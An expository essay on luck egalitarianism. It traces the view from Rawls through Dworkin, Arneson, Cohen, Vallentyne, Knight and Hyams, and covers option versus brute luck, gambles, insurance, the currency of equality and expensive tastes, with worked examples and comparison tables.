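# Luck egalitarianism and responsibility: which inequalities are unfair

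## What does luck egalitarianism say, and where did it come from?

Luck egalitarianism is a view about distributive justice, the part of political philosophy concerned with who should have how much. On this view, it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Philosophers developed it during the 1980s, largely in response to John Rawls, and by 2013 it had become the most widely discussed theory of distributive justice after Rawls's own, according to Knight's *Luck Egalitarianism* (2013).

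Suppose Ana and Dev both reach fifty with equally little saved, while their neighbour Carla has plenty. Ana grew up in a poor household near a bad school and has never found work that paid enough for her to save. Dev had the same upbringing as Carla and has always earned the same wage, but he spent freely on travel and restaurants, knowing he would have less later. A luck egalitarian calls the gap between Ana and Carla unfair but does not object to the gap between Dev and Carla.

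The definition mentions both fault and choice because people can choose to be worse off without doing anything wrong. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) imagines two people who could live equally well with the same effort. One looks after her own interests, while the other devotes herself to a cause such as saving the whales and ends up with fewer of her own wants satisfied. Arneson finds no fault in the campaigner, but thinks it would be out of place to insist on equalising their welfare, since the campaigner's own decision accounts for the shortfall.

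The name "luck egalitarianism" can mislead by suggesting that equality matters because it removes luck from people's lives. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that equality doesn't remove luck, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* illustrates her point with two castaways, one who lands on a lush island and one who lands on a barren one. An outsider then dumps a shipload of fertiliser on the barren island, making the two equally well off. Neither castaway controlled this result, so their equality is as much a matter of luck for them as their inequality was.

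Luck egalitarians usually concede this point. They take equality as the default and use luck to decide which departures from it are acceptable. A departure may be fair if the worse-off person chose the course that left her worse off. This makes the theory less ambitious than its name suggests, because it offers little reason to reconsider to someone who sees nothing wrong with inequality. Arneson says that he is writing for egalitarians, not for their opponents.

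Luck egalitarianism is the best-known version of responsibility-sensitive egalitarianism, which includes any view that takes equality as the default and lets responsible choice justify some inequalities. Some writers use the two names interchangeably, but Brouwer and Kloeg (2025) point out in *Luck egalitarianism* that some responsibility-sensitive views are not luck egalitarian. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne, for example, thinks justice requires equally good prospects at the start of life. If two people begin with equal prospects and the same risk of malaria, he does not think justice requires compensating the one who catches it. Luck egalitarianism, on the definition above, counts the resulting inequality as unfair, because that person is worse off through no fault or choice of her own.

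### Rawls and the two lotteries

Luck egalitarianism grew out of Rawls's complaint about free markets in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). He describes a society with equal basic liberties, a market economy and what he calls formal equality of opportunity, meaning that positions are open to all and employers fill them on relevant qualifications alone. But nobody tries to even out what people bring to the competition, so incomes at any moment reflect the accumulated effects of earlier advantages, such as a family's ability to develop its children's talents, as well as accident and good fortune. Rawls objects that these factors are "arbitrary from a moral point of view" and should not shape people's shares as they do.

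Philosophers usually present this complaint in terms of two lotteries. The social lottery determines the family and class a person is born into, and the natural lottery determines her inborn abilities. Nobody can deserve the result of either.

Rawls first considers fair equality of opportunity, which remedies only the social lottery. It requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social origin. The miner's daughter and the surgeon's daughter, if equally able and keen, should have the same chance of becoming surgeons. This takes far more than letting everyone apply, and Rawls mentions schools that even out class barriers and measures to prevent excessive concentrations of wealth.

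Rawls still finds the remedy defective. Even if it worked perfectly, inborn talent would continue to determine who earns what, and he sees no more reason to let the natural lottery determine incomes than to let class determine them. The remedy also can't work perfectly while families exist, because home life affects how far a child's abilities develop and even how willing she is to try. Rawls calls the position unstable because a person who objects to the influence of class will, on reflection, object to the influence of talent too.

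Luck egalitarians accept that last step, so their view goes further than both kinds of equal opportunity. The table shows when a difference in earnings between two people is objectionable under each standard.

| Source of the higher income | Formal equality of opportunity | Fair equality of opportunity | Luck egalitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law bars the other person from the job | Objection | Objection | Objection |
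| Richer parents paid for better schooling | No objection | Objection | Objection |
| Greater inborn talent | No objection | No objection | Objection |
| A free choice to work longer hours | No objection | No objection | No objection |

Luck egalitarians object when differences in talent leave some people better off than others, but they can still want the most skilled candidate to perform a surgery.

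From here, Rawls himself took a different approach. His difference principle allows the better-off to have higher expectations only as part of a scheme that improves the expectations of the least advantaged. The principle is about how much the least advantaged have, regardless of how they came to be in that position. Brouwer and Kloeg report that critics therefore complained that it would require transfers to people whose need results from their own avoidable idleness.

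Scholars disagree about whether Rawls was effectively a luck egalitarian. Those who think he came close cite his remarks about the lotteries. They argue that if the trouble with natural liberty is that unchosen circumstances shape people's shares, the neatest solution would be to limit the influence of circumstances and leave room for choice. Samuel Scheffler, Samuel Freeman and Jon Mandle resist this reading, and there is good support for their position in Rawls's text. He warns that none of his remarks about the lotteries is strictly an argument for his own principles, which have to rest on what people would rationally agree to in the "original position", his imagined fair starting point for choosing the rules of a society. The remarks make his conclusion look less extreme but don't prove it. Rawls seems to have given luck egalitarians their starting intuition without holding their theory.

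Rawls did give responsibility some role. In a 1982 essay he argued that people with expensive tastes have no claim to a larger share, because citizens play some part in forming their own preferences. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, found this hard to reconcile with Rawls's doubts about rewarding effort. People are partly responsible for both how hard they try and what they like, so Cohen asked why they should get no reward at all for their effort yet bear the full cost of their expensive tastes.

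### Choice enters the theory

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made choice central to the debate about equality in 1981 with his two-part article "What Is Equality?". In the first part, he argues against the idea that everyone should have the same level of welfare. His example is Louis, who deliberately cultivates a taste so expensive that he needs extra money to be as content as everyone else (Cohen mentions ancient claret and plovers' eggs). Equality of welfare seems to require other people to pay for Louis's taste.

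In the second part Dworkin proposes equality of resources instead, and uses an imaginary auction and insurance scheme to work out what an equal share is. A review in the *Philosophical Review*, *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), sums up his aim as a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People may end up with more because they invested when others consumed, or took more profitable work, but not because they were born with abilities for which others will pay. Dworkin also separated brute luck, the result of a risk that a person did not deliberately take, from option luck, the result of a gamble that she should have anticipated and could have declined.

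Opponents of redistribution had long complained that equality makes prudent people pay for reckless ones. After Dworkin, egalitarians could agree that this would be unfair and still object to most of the inequality around them. Cohen credited Dworkin with making choice and responsibility part of egalitarianism, when they had been the strongest weapon of its right-wing opponents.

Knight finds the first clear statements of luck egalitarianism in two 1989 articles, one by Arneson and one by Cohen. Arneson's formula, which is close to the one philosophers still use, is that it is bad, all else being equal, for people to do worse than others "through no voluntary choice or fault of their own". He prefers equal opportunity to equal results because he thinks it morally fitting to hold people responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their voluntary choices.

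Cohen wrote that the purpose of egalitarianism is "to eliminate involuntary disadvantage", meaning disadvantage that does not appropriately reflect the sufferer's choices. He asked whether a badly off person could have avoided her disadvantage and, if not, whether she could overcome it now. If she could have avoided it, she has no claim to compensation under egalitarian justice. If she could not have avoided it but can overcome it now, she may ask others to subsidise the effort, but she cannot expect compensation for staying as she is unless overcoming the disadvantage would cost more than compensating for it.

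Cohen thought he was taking Dworkin's idea further than Dworkin had. Dworkin compensates people for shortfalls in their resources and abilities, but not for expensive tastes. Cohen wanted to compensate them for whatever they could not help, including expensive tastes they never chose to develop. Both would deny Louis compensation, but Dworkin would do so because his tastes are expensive, and Cohen because he chose to develop them.

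None of these writers called the view luck egalitarianism at the time. Elizabeth Anderson coined the term in 1999 in an article attacking the view, where she argued that equality concerns how people stand towards one another, not the correction of bad luck. Scheffler renewed the attack in 2003 and counted Dworkin among the luck egalitarians. Dworkin replied in the same journal and rejected the label. The Wilson Quarterly covered the exchange in *Is Good Luck Unfair?*. Cohen, however, applied the label to himself in his last major book, as David Miller notes in *The Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism*. Dworkin's treatment of unchosen tastes gave him a substantive reason to refuse it. Still, the contrast between choice and circumstance runs through his theory, and most surveys still begin the history of luck egalitarianism with him.

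### Responsibility is not desert

When luck egalitarians hold Dev responsible for being poor, they usually mean something weaker than the moral judgement that he deserves to be poor. A person is responsible for an outcome if it traces back to her agency in the right way, for instance through her choice or her control. She deserves it if it suits her merits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia shows with two examples that a person can be responsible for an outcome without deserving it, or deserve it without being responsible for it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is responsible for his own death, which is part of why others admire him, but he did not deserve to die. A poor saint who stumbles on a gold nugget may well deserve to be rich, but he is not responsible for finding it.

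If the find left the saint richer than equally poor neighbours who never had such a chance, a theory based on responsibility would count the new gap as luck, while one based on desert might justify it. The soldier is the harder case for luck egalitarians, because he chose his loss, but hardly anyone would say that his choice determines what others owe him or his family.

Most luck egalitarians rely on responsibility, which lets them discuss people like Dev without contempt. Cohen says explicitly that a person who cultivates an expensive taste may have good reasons and need not deserve criticism. He only denies that other people have to pay for it. This focus on responsibility departs from Rawls's lotteries, which were about desert: nobody deserves a rich family or a quick mind. The claim that people should bear the consequences of their choices goes further and requires an account of responsibility.

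### Unfair, open to correction, best to correct

A person can call an inequality unfair without saying that anyone should do something about it. Some people die young of diseases that nobody can treat, while others live to old age. A luck egalitarian can call this unfair even though no one has failed in a duty and no policy would help.

Whether the state may step in is a separate question. Suppose everyone in a group freely agrees to a fair lottery and one of them wins a fortune. An egalitarian might regret the gap and also think the state has no right to reverse it. In later work, Cohen suggested that the gap between a winner and a loser who took identical bets may be unfair yet legitimate, in the sense that nobody has a just grievance against it. He thought this might be a reason to refuse to promote gambling, but also a reason not to take back the winnings.

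Even where the state has every right to reduce an inequality, doing so may not be best overall. Cohen grants in his 1989 article that brute luck distributes children into rich and poor families, but also that correcting this might undermine the family as an institution. He imagines an inspector from a Ministry of Equality who comes to the door to ask householders whether they are unusually happy today. He also considers a society that always puts the relief of misery first and so has nothing left for its cathedrals. In his view, such cases show that other values limit how far a society should pursue equality, not that the remaining inequalities are fair.

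Arneson describes a man who grows up in a closed religious community such as the Amish, loses his faith and moves to the city, where he has little idea how to get what he now wants. Arneson thinks that, as far as equality goes, the man may have a claim to more than an equal share of resources. But he would not recommend a policy of compensating people for their upbringing, because the hurt to innocent parents would be out of all proportion to the gain.

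Luck egalitarians can answer many practical objections by keeping these questions apart. If measuring everyone's welfare would take intolerable surveillance, that is a reason not to measure it, but the unmeasured inequality may still be unfair. The drawback is that people who accept that Ana's position is unfair have a reason to help her, but can't say what a government should do until they know what the help would require and what else it would damage.

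## When does a risk someone took make the result fair?

Dev spent his wages knowing that he would have less later, so he got what he chose. Most choices have less predictable results. Suppose he had instead saved the money and bought shares that looked sound, but the company collapsed, while a neighbour who took the same kind of risk retired rich. Dev chose to buy the shares but did not choose the collapse, and luck egalitarians disagree about whether he has a complaint.

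Most answers start from Dworkin's distinction between option luck, which comes from gambles that a person should have anticipated and could have declined, and brute luck, which comes from all other risks. Dworkin's examples, which Brouwer and Kloeg repeat, are a share that changes in value for option luck and a meteorite that hits someone without warning for brute luck. He added that the difference can be a matter of degree. Someone who develops cancer while living a normal life has bad brute luck, but Dworkin thought we might prefer to say that a heavy smoker with cancer lost a gamble.

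A risk that someone could have avoided may still be brute luck if she had no reason to foresee it. Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, gives the example of a man in the late 1970s who could have lowered his risk of AIDS by abstaining from unprotected sex but may have had no way of foreseeing the danger.

### How insurance links the two

Dworkin imagines two people who lead roughly the same lives until one suddenly goes blind. If nobody offered insurance against blindness, the blind person's lower income results from brute luck, and equality supports a transfer to her.

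Now suppose both could have bought insurance at a reasonable price, and the one who went blind had turned it down. Her blindness is still brute luck, because she could not avoid the risk of losing her sight, but insurance would have protected her from also being poor. Dworkin calls the decision to buy or reject insurance "a calculated gamble", so he treats her poverty as option luck even though her blindness caused it.

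This argument only works if the policy would have made up for the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether any sum of money can compensate someone for losing her sight, and notes that a policy that could might be unreasonably expensive. In either case, her disadvantage remains at least partly brute luck. The argument also doesn't apply to people who were born blind and never had a chance to insure. Dworkin proposed a hypothetical insurance market for them, but Pomona College's lecture notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) point out that this does not turn brute luck into option luck as a real policy does, since the person never chose her level of cover.

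### Why Dworkin lets gambles stand

Dworkin thinks that what people give up for the life they choose should match what others give up to make it possible. A cautious person gets security in exchange for forgoing the chance of gain that leads other people to gamble. If she could stay out of a risky venture and later claim part of the winnings, she would get her security without giving up anything for it.

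Dworkin gives a different reason for not redistributing between winners and losers. Suppose two people with 100 each bet everything on a coin toss. One ends up with 200 and the other with nothing. If the state then divided the money equally, both would be back at 100, as if it had banned the bet. Dworkin says that nobody would gamble under such a rule, and that the rule would deprive both the winner and the loser of a life they preferred.

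This is a good argument about the coin toss, where both people wanted the risk and could have kept their money. But people often have to take some risk and can only choose which one.

### A farmer with no safe option

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a choice between two methods of growing a crop. One carries a 75% chance that cold will destroy the crop, and the other a 70% chance that a flood will. Suppose a farmer chooses the first and loses everything to frost. He knew about the risk of frost and could have declined that particular risk, so on Dworkin's definition his loss looks like option luck. Yet he would have been almost as likely to lose the crop with the other method.

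The entry suggests treating luck as a mixture. A result is brute luck to the extent that the person could not influence its expected value, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by probability. If the crop is worth 100, the farmer could expect 25 from the first option and 30 from the second, so his choice could change the expected result by only 5. He faced a 75% risk and could have avoided only 5 percentage points of it, or one fifteenth, so his loss is mostly bad brute luck.

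It is harder to say how much of the lost 100 he should bear. We could charge him 5, the amount by which his choice lowered the expected harvest. Or we could charge him one fifteenth of the loss, about 6.7, because he could have avoided one fifteenth of the risk. These amounts are close, but if the two risks had been 10% and 5%, the first method would still charge him 5, while the second would charge him half the loss, or 50.

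Vallentyne also thinks brute luck has to come in degrees. He imagines a choice between a 50% chance of winning 100 and a 50.00001% chance of winning 100. If any influence were enough to make a result option luck, this tiny difference would turn the whole result from brute luck into option luck. But he doubts there is a plausible way to divide a result between the two, and he regards this as a fundamental problem for anyone who wants to equalise brute luck.

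Vallentyne finds that asking whether a person had a *reasonable* way to avoid a risk gives strange results in some cases. The test gives the right result for lightning strikes, which nobody thinks are option luck even though we could all reduce our risk by lying on the ground all the time. But suppose a woman can either get an education and live a wonderful life or become a drug addict and live a terrible one. Education is her only reasonable option, so she could not reasonably have avoided the wonderful life, and the test would count that life as brute luck even though she freely chose it.

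Philosophers also disagree about whether option luck depends on choice or on control. Brouwer and Kloeg give the example of Bert, who rides his motorcycle recklessly and has an accident that would have happened anyway. He should bear the consequences if choice matters, because he chose to ride recklessly, but not if control matters, because he couldn't have prevented the accident. The farmer's case is similar, since he chose his risk but had very little control over whether he lost the crop.

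### Pooling the risk in advance

The legal philosopher Eric Rakowski takes a harder line on gambles than most luck egalitarians. Brouwer and Kloeg sum up his position as "let the chips fall where they may", meaning that people should bear all the consequences of their option luck.

Vallentyne thinks that justice allows the state to leave the results of gambles as they are, but can also allow it to pool them if it announces the scheme beforehand. In his example, water is scarce, and everyone can explore for it or stay at home. Explorers have an 80% chance of gaining 10 units and a 20% chance of gaining nothing, so on average they gain 8. People who stay at home get 7 for certain. If everyone is cautious enough, nobody explores and everyone gets 7.

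Now suppose the state announces that successful explorers will pay a tax of 2 units and unsuccessful ones will receive 8. Exploring now yields 8 for certain, so everyone explores and everyone is better off than before. People have equal opportunities with or without this scheme, but the scheme makes those opportunities more valuable. Vallentyne, who thinks justice is about people's prospects at the start of life, concludes that justice requires the scheme in such a case. He sees nothing special about the rewards people would get without transfers.

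He does object to pooling introduced after the event. A winner can complain if the state invents a tax once she has won, but she can hardly complain about a tax that was part of the rules she knew when she chose.

The example depends on everyone disliking risk. If the explorers would rather have the gamble than a guaranteed 8, pooling makes their opportunities worse, and Vallentyne's argument counts against pooling. Private insurers could also offer the explorers much the same deal, so the case for a compulsory scheme is strongest where the state can run it more cheaply than private insurers can.

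### Knight's argument against all luck

Some luck egalitarians go further and say that unequal results of equal gambles are unfair in themselves, because a gambler is responsible for placing the bet but not for whether it wins. The philosopher Shlomi Segall named this view all-luck egalitarianism, though he does not hold it himself, and Knight (2021) defends it at length in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*.

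Knight begins with two people who lose their homes. Stephanie bought solid shares that had only a 1% chance of leaving her homeless, but the market crashed. Fiona covered her house in flammable liquid and set fire to it, which had a 99% chance of leaving her homeless. Knight thinks that equality gives us more reason to help Stephanie than Fiona, but he admits that a follower of Dworkin could refuse to treat them differently, since both could have declined the risk. So he bases his main argument on Dworkin's own reasons.

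Lucky and Unlucky can each choose between a certain 100 and a gamble with a 95% chance of 200 and a 5% chance of 100. The gamble can't leave them worse off, so any sensible person would take it. Both take it, and Lucky gets 200 while Unlucky gets 100. On Dworkin's definition this is option luck, since they could have declined. But if his reasons support compensating the person who goes blind, they also support compensating Unlucky. He says that we can't explain her lower income by a risk that she took and the other person refused, and that helping her would not deprive them both of a life they prefer. Lucky and Unlucky also took the same risk, and we have no reason to think that either of them wanted risk for its own sake.

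**Step two.** A follower of Dworkin could accept this and make an exception for such cases. Knight considers three ways of doing so.

The narrowest exception covers only gambles that cannot leave a person worse off than playing safe would. If the safe option rises from 100 to 100.01, the gamble no longer qualifies, because the loser would end up 0.01 worse off. That small change would leave the whole gap of about 100 in place.

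Segall's own, wider view is that it is unjust for people to be worse off because of outcomes they could not reasonably have been expected to avoid. Knight objects that the state would need an official account of what is reasonable, and would have to tell people whose choices went badly that they had fallen short of it. Wherever the state drew the line, a tiny difference in the odds or payoffs could again determine whether someone received full compensation or none.

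The last exception uses Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's distinction between two kinds of gamble. In a "gamble proper", the person prefers the gamble to receiving its expected value for certain. In a "quasi-gamble", she would rather have the certain amount and gambles only because nobody offers it. We could then compensate people who lose quasi-gambles and leave the results of gambles proper as they are. Knight's main objection is that when one person loses a quasi-gamble and another wins a gamble proper, the loser has a claim to compensation but the winner has a claim to keep her winnings, so it is unclear who should pay.

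In the third step, Knight concludes that since none of these exceptions works, we should give up the special treatment of option luck. He defines option luck as the outcome of a choice minus its expected value, and would give people the expected value. The gamble that Lucky and Unlucky took has an expected value of 0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 100 = 195, so each has a claim to 195. When there isn't enough to meet every claim, Knight cuts them all by the same percentage. Lucky and Unlucky have 300 between them, so each gets 150.

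Choice still matters on this view. In another of Knight's cases, an inventor takes the same gamble by working on an invention, while her equally capable twin brother takes the certain 100. She has a claim to 195 and he has a claim to 100, whether or not the invention succeeds. Knight argues that this respects ambition better than Dworkin's view, under which a person can save, invest and work sensibly and still end up far behind someone who did none of these things.

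### How strong is the argument?

The first step seems right to me, whatever we call the luck involved, because it is hard to see why Unlucky should have half as much as Lucky. But it only shows that Dworkin's reasons for accepting the results of gambles fail when nobody wanted the risk. It doesn't weaken them for two people who enjoy betting on a coin.

The argument against all luck therefore depends on the second step, whose weakest part is the objection about cautious losers and keen winners. An editor of the journal that published the article replied to Knight that theories of justice are meant for large populations, where cautious people can pool their luck among themselves. Suppose 1,000 cautious people take the gamble that Lucky and Unlucky took, and 950 of them win. If each winner pays 5 and each loser receives 95, all 1,000 end up with 195, and the keen gamblers don't have to contribute.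 Knight answers that luck never divides quite so evenly, and that many philosophers don't think basic principles of justice can depend on population size.

But his own view has a similar difficulty in small groups. Suppose the inventor and her twin are alone and the invention fails. They have 200 between them but claims totaling 295, so Knight's rule gives her about 132 and him about 68. The twin took no risk, yet he loses almost a third of what he had because his sister's gamble failed. With thousands of inventors, the winners would cover nearly all of this loss.

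Knight also has to explain why so many people think the result of an ordinary bet is fair. Arneson describes two people who play a high-stakes game of pure chance, after which the winner invests prudently and the loser never recovers. Arneson sees no case for correcting the inequality. Knight replies that people are responding to other values, such as the welfare and enterprise that come from letting people take risks, and are mistaking that response for a judgement about equality.

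This reply also deals with an objection Duff makes in *Leaving Nothing to Chance by Carl Knight*, a review of the 2025 book in which Knight develops his view. Duff recalls a woman in London who asked him the way to the nearest slot machines, and says that a world without option luck would be drab. Knight can agree and still call the results of gambling unfair, because an unfair inequality may not be worth correcting. But he has not shown that Arneson's loser has a complaint against the winner. Both got the kind of game they wanted, in which one would end up with more than the other.

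### What people would have chosen

In *When do Risky Choices Justify Inequality?*, Hyams (2017) offers a way to treat Unlucky and Arneson's loser differently, by separating the choice to take a risk from the way the risk turns out. Suppose a man walks across a frozen pond and falls through the ice, which leaves him 50 units worse off. Stepping onto the ice had already lowered his expected outcome by 20, and falling through left him another 30 worse off. Hyams thinks the man should always bear the 20, because it follows from his choice. In Hyams's view, he has a claim to compensation for the 30 if he would have taken a safe option with the same expected outcome had someone offered it, but not if he would have preferred the risk.

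On this approach, the farmer should bear a loss of 5, because choosing the field at risk from frost lowered his expected harvest from 30 to 25. If he would have accepted a guaranteed harvest of 25, he should receive 25 after the frost. Knight's view has the same result for a cautious farmer, but the two views differ about people who like risk.

| Position | Two keen gamblers bet on a coin toss | Lucky and Unlucky, both cautious, take a gamble too good to refuse |
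|---|---|---|
| Results must stand | Fair | Fair |
| Pooling announced in advance | Fair, and pooling would make their prospects worse | Pool if this improves everyone's prospects |
| All luck is unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Hypothetical choice | Fair | Unfair |

Hyams applies his test even to people who have no safe option. He imagines someone who has to gamble in a casino but loves gambling and would have done so anyway. The philosopher Michael Otsuka had proposed that the results of a gamble are fair only if the gambler had a reasonable and safe alternative, so under his proposal this person would be entitled to compensation. Hyams thinks the losses should stand.

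This is less convincing when a livelihood is at stake. Suppose two farmers have the same fields and make the same choice, and both lose their crops to frost. The cautious one receives 25 and the one who enjoys risk receives nothing, although neither had a safe option. A luck egalitarian who follows Cohen would ask whether the second farmer chose his taste for risk. If he did not, he seems to be worse off than his neighbour because of his temperament, which is a matter of luck.

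Hyams's test is also hard to apply after the event, since anyone who has lost a gamble has reason to say she would have preferred the safe option. A government could avoid this by asking people beforehand whether they want to exchange their risk for its expected value. In practice, that would mean offering them insurance at a fair price. Dworkin would then treat their answer as itself a gamble.

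## What should people have equally at the start?

Dworkin accepts the results of gambles only if the gamblers started with equal resources. Other luck egalitarians attach a similar condition to choices in general, because two people's choices can hardly justify an inequality between them if one had far better options. Luck egalitarians therefore have to say what people should have equally before making choices. Philosophers call this the currency of equality. Dworkin thinks it is resources, Arneson thinks it is opportunity for welfare, and Cohen thinks it is access to advantage, which includes both resources and welfare.

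### Dworkin's auction and insurance market

Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors who land on an empty island and want to divide everything on it equally. His test of an equal division, which Knight quotes in his survey, is that nobody should prefer anyone else's bundle of resources to her own. Dworkin calls this the envy test, but a survivor who would rather have her neighbour's bundle has a complaint even if she isn't bitter about it.

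Identical bundles would pass this test but could still be unfair. Suppose the person in charge traded all the island's produce for claret and plovers' eggs and gave everyone the same amount. Nobody would want to swap bundles, but a survivor who hates both could complain that the division suited other people's tastes.

Dworkin therefore gives each survivor the same number of clamshells to use as money and auctions everything on the island. Prices change until every lot has a buyer and nobody wants to run the auction again. Each survivor could have bid for any bundle, so nobody prefers anyone else's. A survivor who wants the beach that everyone else wants must pay a lot for it and gets less of everything else. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, Dworkin thinks markets are essential to defining an equal share because the value of what one person holds should reflect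 what other people lose by going without it.

The auction does nothing about differences in people's bodies and abilities. A survivor who was born blind has as many clamshells as the others but would rather be in their position. Dworkin counts health and talent as personal resources. Since people can't transfer these to one another, he would adjust their material resources to make up for the differences.

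One way to do this would be to auction people's labour along with the land. Suppose Adrian could earn a fortune from farming but wants to write poetry. The other survivors would bid high for his working time, so he would have to spend most of his clamshells to keep it, while someone with no marketable skill could keep hers for almost nothing. Dworkin rejects this as "the slavery of the talented".

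For people who never had a chance to insure, he relies instead on his hypothetical insurance market. He asks how much cover people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of blindness and had the same means to insure. Suppose one person in 1,000 is born blind and the average buyer would have chosen a policy that pays 30,000 a year. The premium would be 30 a year, ignoring administrative costs. The state can tax everyone that amount and pay the blind person 30,000 a year.

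Dworkin treats low talent in the same way. People imagine that they know their abilities but not what the market will pay for them, and they insure against being unable to earn a certain income. He expects them to insure for a modest income. Almost everyone would claim on a policy that guaranteed a film star's income, so the premium would be enormous. Anyone who could earn that much would have to do so full time just to pay the premium.

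This gives a government a way to decide how much help to offer, but it leaves large gaps between people who did not choose their talents. Dworkin can reply that people with little talent would have turned down a more generous policy. But that choice is only hypothetical, so a luck egalitarian can still call the remaining gaps unfair.

### Arneson's equal opportunity for welfare

Arneson thinks resources matter because of what people can do with them. He defines welfare as how far a person satisfies the preferences she would have for her own life if she thought clearly and knew all the relevant facts. He adjusts this for preferences that are too fixed to change. If a friend will never enjoy Shelley, a bottle of cheap wine may do more for his welfare than a volume of poems.

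To compare opportunities, Arneson imagines each person facing a decision tree at the start of adulthood. Each choice has possible results with certain probabilities, and each result leads to further choices. Every complete path through the tree is a possible life with an expected level of welfare. Two people have equivalent options if their best paths have the same expected welfare, their second-best paths do too, and so on.

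Arneson requires people's options to be "effectively equivalent", because people with equivalent options may differ in their ability to use them. For example, choosing well might take a calculation that one person finds easy and another cannot do at all. People must be equally good at finding and following the better paths, unless they are themselves responsible for the difference or the less able have better options that exactly make up for it. In a 1995 postscript, he gives guardrails on cliff edges and compulsory pension saving as examples of how a society can help people who are less careful or less far-sighted.

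This condition could change the verdict on Dev and Carla. They had the same upbringing and wage, but if Dev was born with much weaker willpower, Arneson would not say they had equal opportunities to save.

Vallentyne thinks it is too strict to require every path to match, since a better second-best path might make up for a slightly worse best one. He suggests weighting each path by the probability that the person would choose it, an idea he adapts from the economist John Roemer. In his example, a woman has a 20% chance of ending up with a life worth 100 whatever she does. Otherwise she chooses between a life worth 200 and a life worth 0, and she is 90% likely to choose the better one. Her opportunities are worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0) = 164. The same options are worth 148 for someone who is only 80% likely to choose the better life.

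An egalitarian who adopts this measure has to make up the difference of 16. That seems right if the second person can't help being prone to mistakes. But the more a society compensates people for a tendency to choose badly, the less it holds them responsible for their choices.

### Cohen's access to advantage

Cohen agrees with Arneson about choice but thinks welfare is too narrow. His example is Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who is so cheerful that he needs very little to be happy. Egalitarians would still want to give him a wheelchair without first asking how happy he was. Cohen concludes that a lack of resources can give someone a claim to help even when their opportunity for welfare is high.

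He then describes a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Cohen argues that egalitarians would pay for the medicine because of the pain, which is a loss of welfare and not of resources. His own currency, advantage, includes both welfare and resources. He prefers the word "access" to "opportunity" because a weak person may have the same opportunity as a strong one, in the ordinary sense, and still be unable to use it.

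Arneson replies in his postscript that the Tiny Tim example raises a question about what welfare is. If a good life has to include things like mobility, whatever the person's attitude, then Tiny Tim is short of welfare and should have the wheelchair on Arneson's view too. This answers the counterexample, but it also brings Arneson's view much closer to Cohen's.

Cohen's broader measure of advantage makes it harder to tell who is worse off. He gives no rule for how much happiness makes up for being unable to walk, and he complains about the "unlovely heterogeneity" of his own list.

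### Where expensive tastes divide them

All three philosophers oppose compensating Louis for the expensive taste he chose to develop. They disagree about whether to compensate Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it. His neighbour Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, but Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it.

On Dworkin's view, Paul has no complaint, because he can afford to fish as easily as Fred can and so has no reason to prefer Fred's resources. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, because Paul is worse off due to a taste he did not choose. Arneson's view also supports helping him.

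Dworkin could answer that prices show what other people give up, so Paul should pay them like everyone else. But Cohen supposes that photography is expensive only because few people want to do it, so manufacturers can't make cameras cheaply in bulk. As he reads Dworkin, a person has a claim if she cannot find satisfying work because nobody wants to buy what she enjoys making. He thinks it absurd to deny Paul a claim when other people's tastes make satisfying leisure too expensive for him. Dworkin would have to explain why this kind of luck matters for work but not for leisure.

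Dworkin makes an exception for cravings. If someone wishes he did not have a taste, because it frustrates him and gets in the way of what he wants to do, Dworkin treats it as a handicap. Cohen points out that this doesn't help Paul, who doesn't want to stop loving photography and only wishes it cost less. The exception also leaves out people who have never thought about their cravings enough to want to be rid of them.

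Dworkin and Cohen also discussed people who are gloomy by nature. Dworkin suggested asking whether they would have insured against turning out gloomy. Cohen liked the idea but asked why the same test shouldn't apply to tastes that turn out to be expensive.

T. M. Scanlon's example of religious guilt is harder for Cohen. Most believers did not choose their guilt, because their religion came from their upbringing, but compensating them for it seems odd. Cohen responded by adding a condition, so that people have a claim only if they did not choose the disadvantage and "would choose not to suffer from" it. The believer has no claim because he thinks he ought to feel guilty and would not give the feeling up. Someone who loves the music of Alban Berg might also refuse to give up her taste, but she still has a claim because she would choose not to bear the cost of hearing it.

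It therefore matters whether the cost is part of what the person values. A believer whose religion requires a monument may ask for help if monuments happen to be expensive, but not if his religion requires the monument *because* it is expensive.

The condition is less convincing when people have learned to accept a bad position. Cohen himself asks whether others should do nothing for a believer whose life is being ruined by a plainly false belief that God wants him to suffer. Under the amended view, the man has no claim in justice while he believes this. People whose upbringing has thoroughly persuaded them to accept a burden therefore can't claim help with it.

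Even a taste that someone chose can become expensive through bad luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who takes up driving for pleasure when she has good reason to expect cheap petrol, but then the price soars. She chose the taste but not its present cost, and the entry calls this "bad price luck".

Cohen uses another case to distinguish his view from Arneson's and Dworkin's. Jude had very modest desires until he read Hemingway and came to love bullfights. He now needs money to travel to Spain, but still less than other people need to reach an average level of welfare. Arneson would have to keep him poor, since he chose the new taste, while Dworkin would give him a full equal share. Cohen would pay for the trips but expects Jude to accept somewhat less than a full share, because he gets so much welfare from what he has. The table shows what each view implies, as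 Cohen presents them.

| Case | Cohen's reading of Dworkin | Arneson in 1989 | Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Tim needs a wheelchair | Pay | Don't pay if he has enough opportunity for happiness | Pay |
| A man needs medicine for pain, not for movement | Don't pay | Pay | Pay |
| Louis chose an expensive taste | Don't pay | Don't pay | Don't pay |
| Paul has an expensive taste he did not choose | Don't pay | Pay | Pay |
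| Jude chose a costlier taste but is still easy to please | Full equal share | Keep him poor | Somewhat less than a full share |

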